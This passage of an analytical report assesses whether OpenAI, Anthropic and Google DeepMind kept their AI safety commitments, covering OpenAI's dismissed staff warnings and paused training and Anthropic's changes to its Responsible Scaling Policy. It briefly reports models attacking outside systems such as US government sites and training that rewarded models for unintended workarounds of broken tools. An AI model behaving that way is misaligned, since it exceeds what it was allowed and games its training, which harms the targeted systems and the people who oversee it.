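| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" |

The investigation also found that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around broken tools in ways nobody intended, which can teach them to do it again.

The emails and the technical report both indicate that OpenAI had reason to watch its tests more closely. They don't establish that the executives who dismissed the emails knew about the June alert, which on-call staff handled. The stronger charge, that leaders knowingly let a dangerous test continue, would need evidence linking those executives to the alert.

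OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for reporting them and acts at once when outside researchers find security flaws. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Times report, quotes him as also saying that OpenAI needed to improve faster. Some of those researchers, who had found ways to see employees' internal messages and users' chat logs, disagreed and said OpenAI had at first disregarded them.

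Experts also told the Times that OpenAI had disclosed more worrying incidents than its rivals, including attempts to break into US government websites. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of safety by itself, because a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will have a higher count. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests.

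OpenAI slowed down after the attack. Fortune reported on 18 August that the company had paused AI training for two weeks. By the end of September it had paused training its most advanced model and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026). A finished model earns nothing if withheld, so this decision cost OpenAI more than most statements about caution cost a developer. But OpenAI acted after the harm, which a more careful response in May or June might have prevented.

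### The delayed share offering

On 12 September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying the work that safety required made it an "ill-advised moment" (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He later said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu noted that the company was meanwhile reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

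Staying private spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price, but not pressure from investors, who in 2025 had made part of their money conditional on a new corporate structure without capped returns. Safety may not have been the only reason to delay going public. State attorneys general were looking into the Hugging Face attack, and few companies would choose to sell shares at such a time.

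### Anthropic

| Statement | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023: Anthropic does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities | It became one of the two leading developers | Untestable |
| September 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | Anthropic made the promise depend on its rivals in February 2026 | Changed openly |
| February 2026: build a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards by January 2027 | Finished in October 2026, by its own assessment | Kept early |
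| June 2026: expects to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably do | They have not | Untestable so far |
| September 2026: admit embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals | A METR team started in October | Kept |
| September 2026: developers must improve their models more slowly | Anthropic delayed its next model briefly but continued to raise money for growth | Partly kept |

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, centered on a promise to pause. The first version sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter ones for more capable models. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the commitment also covered deployment.

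The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes it possible to follow what happened to the promise:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the pause; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three; removed a fixed safety margin from its tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added capability thresholds; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
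| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer required the security for level 3 to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Made the pause depend on rivals; added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Added that Anthropic might pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
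| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a risk report |

Some changes tightened the standards and others relaxed them. The most uncomfortable is version 2.2, because Anthropic relaxed the security standard for level 3 in the same month that it first applied that level to a model. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from many users having access to an unguarded model, and that the few insiders who might steal one added little to it. That may well be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

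### What replaced the promise to halt

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally. It made three narrower commitments concerning competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic has to do |
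|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match their safety or better it, and delay if necessary |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

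None of these commitments requires Anthropic to stop in a close race against a careless rival, which was roughly its position in 2026. OpenAI's best model was slightly ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in September, so Anthropic had no clear lead. The second commitment applies only if every such rival is careful, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" stopping anyway, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

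Much also depends on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold, which is two years of progress in one. Version 3.4 specifies that a steady overall pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate covers only clearly defined tasks, but it is close enough to the doubling threshold for the wording to matter.

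Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before researchers finished. Second, governments had done little, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

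Ambiguous tests are a reason to design better tests or to pause sooner, but they don't explain why a pause should depend on competitors. The argument about rivals has to justify that condition. Anthropic's version is that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly. It could instead have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, which it wrote would have undermined the policy's intent.

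### Was the promise ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also conceded that many people had understood the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

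A reader who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* remembered Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, usually to contrast it with vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments.

Both accounts can be true. Anthropic followed the written procedure for changing the policy and announced the change, so it is too strong to say that it broke the written commitment. But if employees used the promise to reassure people, those people had reason to rely on what they heard. Negotiators should therefore find out who can amend a promise before they consider its contents.

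### Anthropic at the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to accelerate progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It waited to release a model until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which gave rivals time to release a popular chatbot first.

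Anthropic's written policy covers publishing and timing. Some people heard a promise never to push the frontier forward, but the policy doesn't contain one, so there is no firm promise to test. Still, Anthropic's position has changed a great deal. It once held back a model to avoid starting a race, and it now competes for first place.

Amodei defends being at the frontier as part of Anthropic's "race to the top". He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then became more interested in those practices. The evidence for this is his own account. In a footnote he adds that the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So Anthropic could have stayed a little behind and kept some of its influence. The disagreement is over how much it would have lost, which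 nobody has measured.

Some of Anthropic's staff no longer accept the argument. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over AI safety, and on the day Anthropic's shares began trading he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. People who give up a job at a company about to sell shares are probably sincere, but their departures are better evidence of a disagreement over strategy than of a particular broken promise.

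### Spending and pacing

Anthropic's spending is in tension with its calls to slow down AI development. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft and announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centers. In a leaked prospectus described by Basu, the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

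Such commitments don't oblige Anthropic to train more powerful models, since it can use the same chips to serve customers. But the company has to pay for them out of future revenue, and customers tend to pay for the best model. The more it has promised suppliers, the more a long delay in development would hurt its finances. Contracts that let it postpone deliveries during a slowdown would make its support for pacing more credible.

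Anthropic has also done some things it had not promised, such as delaying its next model and keeping new models out of capability research for two weeks. It also judged that it had met one published safety goal almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. To decide whether it had met the goal, Anthropic compared the system's results with what outside hackers found when offered rewards between April and September 2026. Because the company both set the goal and graded the result, an outside check would be useful.

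### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has made fewer distinctive promises, so there is less to compare. In July 2023, Google committed at the White House to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all significant new public models within scope. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation by the time the model became generally available.

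The White House text set no deadline for reports and made no exception for experiments. Google's report came after people had been using the model for three weeks, too late to help them decide whether to start, so Google partly kept the commitment. It fully kept its promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

Google's leaders' support for slowing down can't be tested yet. Hassabis has backed a coordinated slowdown but named no limit, date or condition for Google, so almost anything the company does next would be consistent with what he has said. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the competitors' agreement in September rare but wrote that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. Google did go beyond its formal promises in early 2026, when it gave METR access to its best internal models.

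### Why companies changed course

Competition explains more of this record than anything else. OpenAI's executives cited a release schedule when they turned down the two employees, and Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for rewriting its policy. Anthropic's choice of which promises to keep also fits this explanation. It kept its promise to build the level 3 safeguards, which it could do "at reasonable costs". Before its other promises fell due, it changed the ones it expected to be expensive.

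However, competition doesn't explain why OpenAI came to support stricter laws in 2026 or why both companies accepted delays, since it would lead a company to abandon restraints. New evidence better explains those changes, which followed a jump in capabilities and a series of alarming incidents. Public pressure rose at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the companies learned and how much they were responding to critics.

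A company can defend changing a promise by saying it was never binding, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to change it. This defense also works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic had written in advance that it might withdraw commitments because of its rivals' behavior. OpenAI gave no such warning about its compute pledge in the announcement that Kahn quotes.

That pledge is also the one most likely to have been insincere. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, which would suggest that the team lost its protector. Another said that it had existed from the start. Even on the more charitable account, OpenAI announced a precise percentage without settling how to count it. That could have been haste as easily as deceit, and in either case a company gets good publicity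 from a pledge before it has to deliver.

Several promises fall due soon. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It must also decide that month whether its security and alignment work has gone well enough to begin training its next model. Extending the delay would reduce its lead and would be stronger evidence of sincerity than the original six weeks. OpenAI's four-year compute pledge ends in July.
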